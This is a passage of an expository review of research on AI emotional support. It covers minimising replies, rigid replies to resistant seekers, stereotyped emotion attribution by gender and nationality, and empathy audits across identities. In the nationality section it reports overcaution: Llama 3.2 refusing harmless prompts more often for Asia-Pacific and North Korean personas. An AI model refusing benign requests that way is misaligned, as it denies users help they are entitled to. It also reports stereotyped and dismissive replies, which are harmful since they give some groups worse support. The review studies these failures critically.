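Cheerfulness can also fail to comfort someone. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel (2026) studied supportive replies whose optimism doesn't match the person's distress. They collected 745 Reddit posts, each with its top-ranked human reply, and had Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model from 2024, answer the same posts. They classed the 379 posts from forums on stress and grief as severe and the 366 from forums on advice and uncertain relationships as mild.

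Two trained annotators labelled each reply, and a reply could have more than one label:

| Label | What the reply does | Invented reply to the failed exam |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | Overlooks or invalidates the concern | "Stop dwelling on it and move on" |
| Minimising | Plays down the feelings with generic advice | "Everybody fails sometimes, so get some fresh air" |
| Unrealistic | Offers optimism detached from the situation | "Believe in yourself and you'll pass next time" |

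The human repliers seem to have taken more care in severe cases, minimising in 26.8% of them compared with 56.8% of mild ones. The model's replies seem to have been less careful in severe cases, with minimising rising from 19.4% of mild cases to 33.0% of severe ones. In severe cases the model was also dismissive more than twice as often as people were, at 15.4% compared with 7.0%.

The finding about severe distress calls for caution because it depends on the least reliable labels. Annotators agreed very well on misplaced positivity in the mild cases (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce) but poorly in the severe ones (0.31). Chance could also explain the six-point gap in minimising between the model and people in severe cases, though not the gap in dismissiveness. Severity was assigned by forum, so the comparison mixes the depth of the distress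 with its subject and with the many other differences between advice and grief forums.

The annotators also chose which reply in each pair gave more emotional relief. They preferred the model's reply in 65.8% of mild cases and the person's reply in 50.1% of severe ones. The published percentages for severe cases add up to only about 84%, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

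Almajed and ALdayel tried to correct the problem by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B on 1,047 replies with a strong emotional reaction and, separately, on 1,047 with a weak one. Surprisingly, the more emotional examples appeared to produce more easy reassurance. After training on them, 62.1% of Mistral's replies to mild posts and 53.4% of Llama's replies to severe posts were minimising. After training on the restrained examples, 58.4% and 54.2% of these replies, respectively, had no misplaced positivity. However, the labels came from a classifier with an average F1 score of only 0.52.

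This is reasonable evidence that a small model from 2024 comforted grieving people badly, but it is weak evidence about the systems most people use in late 2026.

### Seekers who are hard to help

In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) give newer models a harder test. They argue that simulated seekers are usually too cooperative. These seekers describe their problem clearly, accept suggestions and cheer up within a few turns, so a standard reply suits them.

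Eight experienced counsellors played difficult people seeking help in conversations with Chinese support systems. In interviews afterwards, they complained of repetitive validation, template-like phrasing and too much agreement. Many systems offered a little empathy and then advice, without first finding out what had happened.

The researchers then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to build a simulated seeker from these sessions. It gave short or vague answers, revealed little and resisted suggestions. They tested 17 systems with this seeker and with a cooperative one, using 50 cases each, and an LLM judge scored the conversations from 1 to 5. GPT-5.4 did best overall, but its scores were much lower with the resistant seeker than with the cooperative one, falling by 63% to 1.82 for keeping the seeker engaged and by 69% to 1.52 for improving the seeker's mood.

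The test's design caused much of that fall. The simulation had a 30% chance of forcing the seeker's mood to worsen, whatever the supporter had just written. If that chance applied at every turn, the probability of at least one forced decline in ten turns would be 97%. The researchers had also instructed the seeker to be unengaged, which partly explains the low engagement.

The differences between systems are more informative, because every system faced the same kind of seeker. GPT-5.4 scored 3.02 for adapting its strategy, GPT-4o scored 1.46, and the seven models built specifically for emotional support scored between 1.00 and 1.30. In one conversation, the seeker rejected GPT-5.4's opening question and asked for concrete help. The model acknowledged the mismatch and gave specific guidance. When the seeker objected that the suggested wording would never persuade their mother, GPT-5.4 switched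 from persuasion to setting boundaries. EmoLLM, one of the specialised models, kept recommending patience, communication and relaxation after the seeker had called such suggestions impractical.

Specialised training may have caused some of this rigidity. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen3 model on conversations generated by GPT-5.4. Its adaptation score rose from 1.28 to 2.14 when the seekers in those conversations were cooperative, to 2.50 when they were difficult and to 2.62 when the two were mixed. A model trained only on conversations with people who welcome advice has little chance to learn how to respond to those who don't.

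These results support the claim that standard comfort serves some people badly, but they come from an LLM judge scoring simulated people, and only in Chinese. Real seekers who find a reply useless can leave, and none of these studies measured whether those who do are worse off.

### The case for a standard reply

Human support varies partly because some of it is bad. Almajed and ALdayel collected top-ranked human replies from the advice forums, and more than half of them played down the person's feelings. The small model did this about a third as often. A person whose friends are impatient or unkind could gain a lot from a reply that reliably acknowledges the problem, even if thousands of others receive nearly the same one.

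Constant availability, which users in the seven-country survey valued most, strengthens the case. Participants in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) appreciated it especially when they had nobody else to turn to. They were equally drawn by the lack of social consequences, such as rejection or becoming a burden. Some also changed their prompts or reloaded replies until they got the kind of support they wanted, so users can improve on a poor first reply. This probably helps the withdrawn seekers in the Chinese test least, because they would have to explain what they wanted.

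*Beyond Judgment* (2026), a survey of 107 mothers, found more mixed results. The survey asked whether a model's logical explanations gave more peace of mind than a person's generic "it's okay". Of the mothers, 26.2% said yes, 19.6% said no, and the rest said that models and people serve different emotional roles. But 42.1% said models did not help fill the gap when a husband or partner was unavailable. A model's dependable basic comfort may be worth less to someone who also needs another adult in the house.

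*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares support from a model with support from a human more directly. In its experiment, participants recalled a recent emotional experience and chose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner at random, told them which kind it was, and gave them five minutes to chat by text. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and the final analysis covered 944 people.

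Among people who had chosen the AI, those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a stranger, and they rated their partner's empathy 0.72 points higher. Among people who had chosen a human, the AI had no clear advantage in empathy, enjoyment or the wish to continue. They found the AI slightly more satisfying (by 0.52 points), but only when the researchers combined the two studies. An LLM judge rated the AI's messages equally empathic whether or not the person had wanted an AI, so the difference probably lay in how people received them.

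The experiment therefore supports both sides. Similar messages pleased some people much more than others, as we would expect if people's needs differ. Yet even people who had wanted a human rated the AI about as well as they rated a stranger. But the stranger was an untrained participant in the same experiment, and a close friend would be a much tougher comparison.

None of these advantages requires every reply to be alike. A model could reliably acknowledge what a person has said and then vary what follows, as GPT-5.4 did when its first approach failed. The need for a dependable minimum is a reason to keep the quality of replies consistent. It justifies repeating the same content only when a model can't judge what would suit the person better.

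### A loss of variety across society

Even if models give varied replies, one person can still receive an unsuitable one. A standard reply could also make comfort more uniform across society, even if it helped everyone who received it. People might get used to validation followed by a list of suggestions, come to expect it from friends, and start to offer it themselves. Friends who comfort by joking, cooking or sitting quietly might then seem to be doing it wrong.

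For this to happen, people would first have to turn to models more, and then carry the models' style into their relationships with each other. Shi and colleagues have evidence about the shift towards models. After the five-minute chats, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The group sizes in the study allow a comparison with what the same people had chosen beforehand:

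| Assigned partner | Chose AI before the chat | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Overall, talking to the AI hardly changed the share of participants who preferred it. Most of the gap arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to do so again. Participants had expected people to be much more judgemental than AI, but those who talked to a human found them less judgemental than expected. These results are more hopeful than the study's conclusion that people's choices gradually lead them away from human connection.

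A second experiment, run with OpenAI, better supports that conclusion. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, with topics assigned at random. At the start and end, they said whether they would choose AI to discuss personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

| Conversation topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
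| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Because the researchers assigned the topics, personal conversation probably caused the shift. Most participants would still choose a human, though, and the experiment measured stated preferences, not whom they actually confided in. It also had no group that spent the month talking to a person, and the short chats suggest that such a group might have shifted in the opposite direction.

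Validation, the most standard comforting tactic, may contribute to the shift. People whose feelings ChatGPT validated more often were more likely to prefer AI at the end. Each standard deviation increase in validation was associated with roughly double the odds of preferring AI, after adjusting for initial preference and assigned topic. But people who opened up more would also have received more validation, and opening up may itself have made them warm to the AI.

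Neither experiment tested whether people carry a model's style of comfort into their own relationships. After the short chats, participants rated only the partner they had just talked to, so the researchers couldn't see whether an AI's comfort had changed what people expected from a human. They also didn't examine how participants comforted others. To test this, researchers could ask people to write to a distressed friend before and after a month of personal conversations with a model, then code the tactics in their messages and compare them with those used by people who had discussed neutral subjects.

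The evidence of harm to individual users is therefore indirect but real. It includes unsuitable replies in labelled data, complaints from counsellors, and the correlation described earlier between repeated tactics and less willingness to return. There is also a plausible mechanism by which people could come to comfort each other in less varied ways, and some evidence that preferences move towards AI, but there is no measurement of whether variety has fallen.

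### What developers have changed

In 2026 OpenAI began to treat stock reassurance as a fault. According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, users had complained on Reddit that ChatGPT told them to breathe or stop spiralling when they only wanted information. Some felt "infantilized", and some cancelled their subscriptions. These users weren't distressed, so no kind of comfort would have suited them.

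In the release note *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (3 March 2026), OpenAI admitted that the previous model, GPT-5.2 Instant, could sound overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. It said the new model would use fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." In OpenAI's example, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The old model opened with "you're not broken, and it's not just you", which OpenAI called unnecessary and unhelpful.

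The new model's reply is less different than that suggests, because it drops the blunt opening phrase but keeps the reassurance. It opens by saying that many smart and attractive people struggle with dating there, usually not because anything is wrong with them. It later says that the user might not be the problem and that this is not a personal failure. OpenAI published figures for the reduction in factual errors but none for stock comfort, so outsiders can't tell how much the habit changed across ordinary conversations.

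Removing such phrases for everybody could also disappoint people who find them soothing. Users can adjust the model's warmth in the settings, which helps those who know what they want and where to find the option. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) introduced a new default model with a more natural tone and replies tailored to what users had shared before. From June the free version also tailored its replies, but it draws on fewer past chats. People who rely on a free chatbot because they have no other support may therefore get less tailored replies.

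## Gender and nationality stereotypes in judging what people feel

A model can't tailor its reply to a feeling it has misjudged. Suppose the person who failed the accounting exam is angry because the college changed the syllabus a month before. A model that mistakes the anger for sadness might console them and suggest rest, when they wanted to talk about the unfairness or how to appeal. Researchers call judging what someone feels "emotion attribution". They have tested whether models attribute different emotions to women and men, or to people from different countries, when the event is the same.

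### When a difference is a stereotype

A difference between groups isn't necessarily a fault, because the groups may really differ. A test for stereotype amplification therefore compares two gaps, one in the model's output and one in human data. Suppose human labels give sadness to 30% of women and 25% of men, while a model gives it to 60% of the women and 20% of the men. The human gap is 5 percentage points and the model's is 40, so the amplification is

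$$A = (m_w - m_m) - (h_w - h_m) = (60 - 20) - (30 - 25) = 35$$

where $m$ is the model's percentage and $h$ the human one, for women ($w$) and men ($m$). Other invented models, compared with the same human labels, would fail in different ways or not at all:

| Sadness given to women | Sadness given to men | A | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 35 | Amplifies the difference |
| 30% | 25% | 0 | Reproduces the difference |
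| 60% | 55% | 0 | Overestimates everyone's sadness, a simple error |
| 27% | 27% | −5 | Erases the difference |

The calculation also depends on whose labels count as correct, because outside observers may hold the same stereotypes as the model. *Computational emotion analysis with multimodal LLMs* (2025) raises this problem with recordings of actors, in which human raters judged women's emotions to be more intense than men's. A model that widens this gap introduces a bias if the women really showed more emotion, or adds to an existing one if the raters were biased. Labels from the people who had the feelings avoid this problem.

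### Angry men and sad women

*Angry Men, Sad Women* (Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2024) used labels of this kind. Its 7,586 events came from ISEAR, an international survey that asked people to describe times they had felt anger, disgust, fear, guilt, joy, sadness or shame. The researchers used three versions of an instruction to tell five models to answer as a man or as a woman, then asked for the main emotion they would feel during each event.

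Each gender had 113,790 prompts across the five models. The models answered "anger" to 11.6% of the prompts for men and 6.2% of those for women. They answered "sadness" to 9.3% of the prompts for women and 6.1% of those for men. The size of the difference depended heavily on the model:

| Model | Anger, men relative to women | Sadness, women relative to men |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
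| Llama 2 13B | 2.7 times | 2.3 times |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 times | 2.4 times |
| Mistral 7B | 1.2 times | 1.3 times |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |

In one case, a woman described "a serious argument with a dear person" and reported feeling angry. Llama 2 7B attributed anger to the male persona and sadness to the female one. Its explanation for the man mentioned defending himself, while its explanation for the woman mentioned loss and distance.

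To compare the answers with the writers' own emotions, the researchers limited Llama 2 13B to the survey's seven labels. Dividing recall by precision shows how often the model chose an emotion relative to how often the writers had reported it:

| Emotion and persona | Precision | Recall | Model's use relative to writers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger, man | 0.51 | 0.93 | 1.8 times |
| Anger, woman | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.6 times |
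| Sadness, man | 0.85 | 0.88 | 1.0 times |
| Sadness, woman | 0.46 | 0.98 | 2.1 times |

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the model amplifies gender differences. ISEAR contains almost the same number of events for each emotion, so anger and sadness each account for about a seventh of the data. If that holds for both genders, as the survey's design suggests, the gap between men and women in the human data is close to zero for both emotions. The model would have assigned anger to about 26% of men and 9% of women, and sadness to about 15% of men and 30% of women, with gaps of about 17 and 16 points.

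This is good evidence of amplification in one model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with the other four models, because all five had shown similar patterns. The survey can't show whether women feel sad more often than men in daily life, since it asked everybody about the same emotions. It also can't show how a man would have felt in an argument that a woman described.

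### Later tests of gender

*Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (Herbert, Sun and colleagues, 2025) later tested six models without role-play, including GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The models read 1,000 captions describing people in photographs and judged what each person felt, choosing one or more of 26 emotions. They were then asked again with the person's gender changed.

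Herbert and colleagues found statistically significant differences between women and men in only 4 of 155 comparisons, none of which involved anger or sadness. Chance alone would typically produce about eight at their threshold. They still conclude that most of the models are biased, because they count a model as biased if its results for women and men differ on even one emotion. But their statistical test ignored the pairing of the captions, so it could have missed small differences.

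They also tried to remove the bias from Mistral 7B, which started with one significant difference. Telling the model to disregard gender bias had little effect. Adding a matched pair of examples to the prompt resulted in five significant differences, while fine-tuning on captions with the gender swapped left none. Because the model showed so little bias at the start, these results are weak evidence that any of the methods works.

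Models can also treat the genders differently without being told anyone's gender. Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, analysed 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a site where people share their feelings and tag each post with a mood. Older emotion classifiers made more errors on men's posts than on women's, and so did all nine small open language models in the study.

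Men may express their feelings less clearly than women, which could explain these errors without any stereotype in the programs. Human readers also misjudged men more often. In a separate set of 1,001 event descriptions, their majority verdict was wrong for 23.4% of those written by men and 18.2% of those written by women.

The gap varied by mood. On average, the methods detected negative feeling in lonely women's posts about 16% more often than in lonely men's. The difference was only 5% for posts tagged "angry" but 17% for "furious", so the pattern doesn't neatly match the stereotype of angry men. Because the language models chose only between positive, negative and neutral, the study can't show whether they mistook anger for sadness. It does show that a man's distress could go unnoticed even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

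### Nationality personas

In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) extended the ISEAR test to 110 nationalities. They told Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini to answer as a person from each country. The models assigned shame more often to personas from the Asia-Pacific region, fear and joy to those from Africa, and frustration and disgust to those from Eastern Europe.

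The explanations often relied on broad cultural claims. For a heated discussion with a spouse about a new house, Llama 3.2 attributed shame to a Chinese persona, with an explanation based on Confucian family values. It attributed frustration to an Indian persona, on the grounds that such discussions were common in India because of family expectations. It attributed anxiety about the relationship to an American persona, with no reference to American culture.

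Llama 3.2 also refused to answer 6.0% of prompts for Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3.3–3.8% for other regions. For North Korean personas, it refused even prompts about harmless events, such as getting on a crowded bus. GPT-4o mini never refused.

The researchers then limited the models to ISEAR's seven emotions and compared their answers with those of respondents from 16 countries. Accuracy was high for joy (85–98%) and sadness (75–95%) but lower for anger (33–66%) and shame (20–65%). With Chinese personas, the models chose shame for only 34% of the events that Chinese respondents had labelled as shame. A model can therefore predict shame too often for a region and still miss many of the events where people there felt it.

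These accuracy figures don't measure amplification, because the events changed along with the persona. *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution* (Turdubaeva and Lee, 2026) separated the two by giving events from 15 countries to personas from all 15. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged only from 72% to 75% across personas, but from 62% to 80% across the events' countries of origin. Accuracy was lowest on Chinese events, averaging 62%, and using a Chinese persona raised it to 67%.

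Much of the variation between countries in the earlier study may therefore come from the events, or from their translation into English, rather than from the persona. Although accuracy was similar across personas, Turdubaeva and Lee found that the models attributed shame more often to Chinese personas. The models also often mistook anger, disgust and shame for sadness, whatever the persona, so some people would receive comfort for the wrong feeling even without a group stereotype.

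Kamruzzaman and colleagues also combined nationality with gender. Across regions, the models attributed anger and shame more often to men and sadness and fear more often to women, while joy was similar for both. The accuracy figures for individual countries need more caution. Adding "male" lowered accuracy on fear by exactly one percentage point in all 16 countries, and adding "female" raised it by exactly five. Measurements on different people's events would normally vary more, and the paper doesn't explain why these are so uniform.

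Race and disability can also strongly affect how a model identifies emotions. Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, asked Llama 3.1 405B to identify emotions in scenarios written by GPT-4o. When it answered as an Asian person, it often interpreted anger, fear and sadness as shame. When it answered as a physically disabled person, it misidentified 26.5% of all emotions as frustration. The persona was an observer of the scenario, so the result concerns how the model imagines people in a group judge emotions, as well as how it imagines they feel.

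### Naming the country or changing the language

Models can also fail by ignoring real differences between countries. In *CULEMO*, Belay, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this with 400 questions about how people would feel in everyday situations, such as not tipping a waiter. At least five people from each of six countries answered every question, choosing joy, fear, sadness, anger, guilt or no particular emotion. The majority answer in each country became the correct one for that country.

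The researchers asked models the same questions in English and in a local language, with and without a sentence such as "You live in Germany". GPT-4's accuracy changed as follows:

| Country and local language | English, no country (%) | English, country named (%) | Local language, no country (%) | Local language, country named (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 60 | – | – |
| UAE, Arabic | 55 | 55 | 46 | 48 |
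| Germany, German | 46 | 51 | 45 | 50 |
| Ethiopia, Amharic | 48 | 54 | 27 | 29 |
| India, Hindi | 37 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| Mexico, Spanish | 63 | 64 | 64 | 65 |

Naming the country helped GPT-4 a little in most cases. Belay and colleagues report a gain of 21% for Hindi, but their tables show a drop of one point. Switching from English to Amharic had a much larger effect, nearly halving GPT-4's accuracy. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 51% in English and 49% in Amharic when the prompt named Ethiopia.

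The paper also gives seven examples of GPT-4's answers. In six of them, the model chose the same emotion for all six countries, although the human answers differed. For a question about parents arranging their child's marriage without the child's input, it answered "anger" for every country, while the majority in four countries reported no particular emotion. In terms of the earlier calculation, GPT-4 erased differences instead of amplifying them, though seven chosen examples can't show how often this happens.

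The models also tended to attribute emotions to people who reported none. German participants chose "no particular emotion" as their majority answer to 87% of the questions, so always giving that answer would have scored 87%. GPT-4 scored 51% at best, and the most accurate model, Ministral 8B, scored 72%. A model with this tendency might console someone who was only describing their day.

### Does the persona create the stereotype?

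Most of the evidence for amplification comes from prompts that tell a model to take on an identity. One of the instructions in *Angry Men, Sad Women* told the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". When that identity is only "a woman", the model has nothing but gender to distinguish its answers from a man's. It may be acting out a familiar character because it was instructed to. When a model gives emotional support, it has to judge what another person feels instead.

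Herbert and colleagues' results support this objection, since the difference in anger and sadness disappeared when the models judged somebody else. But their experiment also used newer models, photo captions and a longer list of emotions, any of which could explain the change. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) gives another reason for caution, suggesting that explicit descriptions such as "a Hispanic woman" may trigger stereotypes more readily than names, because training text may connect them more directly with claims about the group.

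A model can only act out a stereotype it has learned, and the stereotype can appear without a persona. In *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (2026), GPT-4o guessed the gender of people who had written reviews. When the prompt told it to consider emotion, it linked women's emotion with vulnerability and men's with aggression, and its accuracy rose from little better than chance to 62%. These associations therefore contained some real information about the writers, but that doesn't justify applying them to an individual.

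Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Personalization Trap*, tested a situation closer to ordinary use. They placed a user's profile in the model's memory, without asking the model to play that user, and asked it about other people's emotions, such as how a man called Kevin would feel about an unexpected promotion. The user's background should not affect the answers, and the researchers removed questions that human reviewers thought might depend on it.

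Still, the profiles changed accuracy significantly in 11 of 15 models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.9% without a profile, 80.1% when the user was socially advantaged and 77.4% when the user was disadvantaged. Most of the drop came from having any profile at all, which may have distracted the model. The evidence of unequal treatment is the 2.7-point gap between advantaged and disadvantaged users. Role-play can't explain that gap, but the experiment measured how a user's identity affected the model's judgements about someone else, not about the user.

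A fairer test of the objection would give the same models the same ISEAR events in two forms. In the first, the model would play a woman or a man. In the second, a user would write "I'm a woman" or "I'm a man", describe the event and ask for support. If the gap between genders still appeared in the second form, the persona instruction could not be causing it.

Even this would be simpler than most real conversations. People often reveal their identity indirectly, through a name or a religious practice, and *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) notes that different cues for the same group can lead to different conclusions about bias. Users also describe their feelings in more detail than a one-line survey event, and can correct a model that misreads them. The persona tests show which associations some models have learned, but not how often a model interprets an ordinary user's anger as sadness.

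### From a wrong label to a worse reply

A biased emotion label would matter most if it changed the support that followed. Fang and colleagues tested advice separately by asking three models to choose among possible reactions to an emotional problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made worse choices for female and non-binary users than for male users, according to experts' rankings of the reactions. But the advice test used different situations from the emotion test, so a biased judgement of emotion may not have caused the worse advice. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* (2025) also reports that models' empathy varies with a person's demographic details, but this can also happen when a model labels the emotion correctly.

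Misjudging a user's emotion may sometimes have little effect on the reply. "That sounds really hard" suits both anger and sadness, so stock comfort can hide a mistake that matters only when the model gives advice. None of these experiments tested how a wrong label affects the reply. Researchers could have a model name a user's emotion and write a response, then give it the emotion the user reported and have it write another. If users preferred the second response, and the model had mislabelled one group's emotions more often, the study would link biased emotion attribution to worse support.

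## How replies change when a user's identity is known

A model may judge two people's feelings correctly but still answer them differently, and a counterfactual audit can reveal this difference. *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?* describes an audit with 315 personas, built from eight cultural regions, four genders and six age groups, any of which could be left unspecified (9 × 5 × 7 combinations). In April and May 2025, Llama 3 70B, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash replied to each persona on 300 events from the ISEAR survey.

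### Empathy scores for 315 personas

They scored the replies with EPITOME, a scale that Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) introduced in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. It rates three parts of empathy from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The examples below are possible replies to someone who feels an anxiety attack coming on.

| Part of empathy | What the supporter does | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
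|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | Expresses warmth or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | Shows an understanding of the seeker's feelings | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | Asks about what the seeker hasn't said | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A reply that only gives advice or facts scores 0 on all three. To assign the scores, Sharma and colleagues trained a program on about 10,000 pairs of posts and replies that crowdworkers had labelled.

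The effect of one attribute alone is the average change in score when the researchers add it to an otherwise empty persona:

$$\tau_{\text{alone}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(s,a) - Y(s,\varnothing)\,\big]$$

Here $Y$ is the score of the reply to event $s$, $a$ is the attribute, and $\varnothing$ means no persona. If the reply to a failed exam scores 2 for exploration with no persona and 1 for someone from a Confucian culture, the change is −1. Real users also have an age and a gender, so a second calculation adds the attribute to the rest of a persona, $B$:

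$$\tau_{\text{combined}}(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(s,a,B) - Y(s,B)\,\big]$$

This might compare a woman aged 25–34 from a Confucian culture with a woman of the same age whose culture the prompt leaves out. The calculation then averages over the other ages and genders.

The largest changes were in exploration. In each cell, the first number is the effect of the attribute alone and the second is its effect in combination.

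| Persona | Llama 3 70B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confucian | −0.61, −0.51 | −0.84, −0.43 | −0.71, −0.46 | −0.23, −0.42 |
| African-Islamic | −0.61, −0.46 | −0.68, −0.37 | −0.62, −0.40 | −0.20, −0.35 |
| Protestant European | −0.32, −0.12 | −0.44, −0.15 | −0.51, −0.14 | −0.09, −0.22 |
| English-speaking | 0.07, 0.18 | −0.07, 0.07 | −0.16, −0.02 | 0.01, 0.00 |
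| Gender-queer | 0.01, 0.09 | −0.30, −0.02 | −0.19, 0.05 | 0.17, −0.02 |
| Aged 0–17 | 0.05, 0.10 | −0.22, 0.02 | −0.27, 0.06 | 0.34, 0.08 |

Confucian personas, which cover countries such as China and Japan, got much less exploration from every model. They also got weaker emotional reactions, by 0.10 to 0.56 points alone. But Protestant European personas also got somewhat less exploration, so part of the drop comes from naming almost any culture outside the English-speaking world. The gap between Confucian and Protestant European personas is therefore a better measure of unequal treatment. In combination, this gap ranges from 0.20 to 0.39 points on a scale with a maximum of 2, and it is in the same direction in all four models.

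The results for gender-queer personas are less stable. GPT-4o mini explored much less with them than with men when gender was the only attribute, but the difference nearly disappeared once the persona included an age and a culture. In a separate task, naming the user's emotion, three of the four models attributed more anger to gender-queer personas than to people with no stated identity. When age was combined with other attributes, users under 18 got replies that were 0.05 to 0.20 points warmer. This may be appropriate, since most adults would speak more gently to a child.

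The researchers also looked for words that Llama 3 70B used more often with one group than with the others. It used "filial" and "piety" more often with Confucian personas, "prayer" and "forgiveness" with Catholic Europeans, and "dude" with men. Filial piety is the duty to respect one's parents. If the person who failed the accounting exam got a reply about this duty, the reply would make the same mistake as the invented one about Nigerian families.

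However, the prompt encouraged such replies. The user introduced themselves in phrases such as "0-17 age category, Protestant Europe culture and male gender", then asked for a response based on "my description and identity". A model that mentioned filial piety was therefore following instructions, as in the earlier persona tests.

EPITOME also gives a high interpretation score to a specific guess about the seeker's feelings, even if nothing the seeker said supports it. A stereotype can therefore raise a reply's empathy score. For example, "You must feel you've shamed your family" would probably score 2 for interpretation.

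### Race and empathy in GPT-4

An earlier study, *Can AI Relate* (Gabriel, Puri and colleagues, 2024), used the same scale to look for a lack of empathy towards particular racial groups. The study had GPT-4 guess the race of people who had posted on mental health forums, sometimes from clues such as a mention of knotless braids. It then compared the empathy of GPT-4's replies to 253 posters the model classified as Black, 58 as Asian, 47 as White and 520 whose race it couldn't guess.

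Replies to Black posters scored 2–15% lower (2–13% in the abstract) than replies to White posters or posters of unknown race, and replies to Asian posters scored 5–17% lower. Human replies on the forums showed a similar pattern, averaging 0.447 for Black posters and 0.503 for White posters.

These posts differed in subject as well as in the writer's apparent race, so subject could explain some of the gap. Gabriel and colleagues also ran a counterfactual audit with 11 posts that gave no clue to the writer's identity. They added either a statement such as "I am a 32yo Black woman" or a hint such as a mention of natural hair. GPT-4's average empathy scores for the altered posts ranged from 0.47 to 0.55, close to the 0.53 for the unaltered posts. Human replies varied more, from 0.34 to 0.54. Eleven posts are too few to rule out a small bias in GPT-4, but the test gives little evidence of gaps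 as large as those in the forum data.

The researchers also tried two prompts as remedies on the forum posts. When they told GPT-4 not to use race, gender or age, a significant gap remained between Black posters and posters of unknown race. No significant gaps remained when they told it to use these attributes, although the same instruction failed with GPT-3.5. There were so few White and Asian posters, however, that a gap could have remained without being statistically significant.

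### One added sentence

In November 2026, a much larger audit, *CompAIssionate Other* (Goel, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a model blames a person's distress on their identity, as well as whether it treats them less kindly because of it. The audit used 654 Reddit posts that expressed suicidal thoughts, 500 posts about self-harm from a second dataset, and 153 Reddit posts about loneliness or lack of love with no sign of suicide risk. The researchers left out any post that already mentioned the kinds of identity they were testing.

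Each post appeared in 16 versions. One was unchanged, and the other 15 opened with an added sentence, such as "I'm an immigrant." Nine of these sentences named a marginalised identity (gay, lesbian, bisexual, trans, Black, Latino, Muslim, disabled or immigrant), and four named a majority identity (straight, cisgender, White or Christian). The last two described the writer as a student or a teacher, to check whether any personal detail would have the same effect.

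Six models answered every version under two prompts, producing about 251,000 replies. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.5 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model. None was among the strongest systems of late 2026. The first prompt asked for a kind, clear and helpful reply from an empathetic assistant. It did not mention identity, so the main objection to the persona experiments does not apply here.

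Identity made little difference on the usual measures of safety. Models recognised suicide risk at rates ranging from about 50% for Phi-4-mini to 96–98% for Gemini, but each model's rate differed by less than two percentage points between marginalised and majority identities. The rate at which each model offered crisis resources, such as a helpline number, also differed by less than two points. Refusal rates differed by at most two points in all but one comparison, and no model refused marginalised writers more often. Goel and colleagues also counted replies as refusals if they offered only generic reassurance that could follow almost any post, so the refusal rates include the emptiest stock comfort.

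The models did explain the distress differently depending on the user's identity. On the suicidal posts, Gemini attributed the distress to a marginalised identity in 4.6% of replies and to a majority identity in 0.5%. On the self-harm posts, the figures were 8.7% and 0.3%. Qwen's results were almost the same, at 4.8% and 0.5% on the suicidal posts and 8.9% and 0.2% on the self-harm posts. GPT-4o mini, Llama and MedGemma showed much smaller gaps, of 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points, and Phi-4-mini almost never attributed distress to identity.

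The rates also depended on the identity. The table pools the results for all six models under the first prompt. Its last column gives the share of replies to self-harm posts that offered a resource specific to the writer's group, such as the Trevor Project, a crisis service for young LGBTQ+ people.

| Identity in the added sentence | Distress attribution, suicidal posts (%) | Distress attribution, loneliness posts (%) | Distress attribution, self-harm posts (%) | Group-specific resource, self-harm posts (%) |
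|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigrant | 5.1 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| Trans | 3.5 | 8.6 | 5.7 | 27.5 |
| Disabled | 1.4 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Black | 2.1 | 6.6 | 3.0 | 11.6 |
| Gay | 1.6 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 26.6 |
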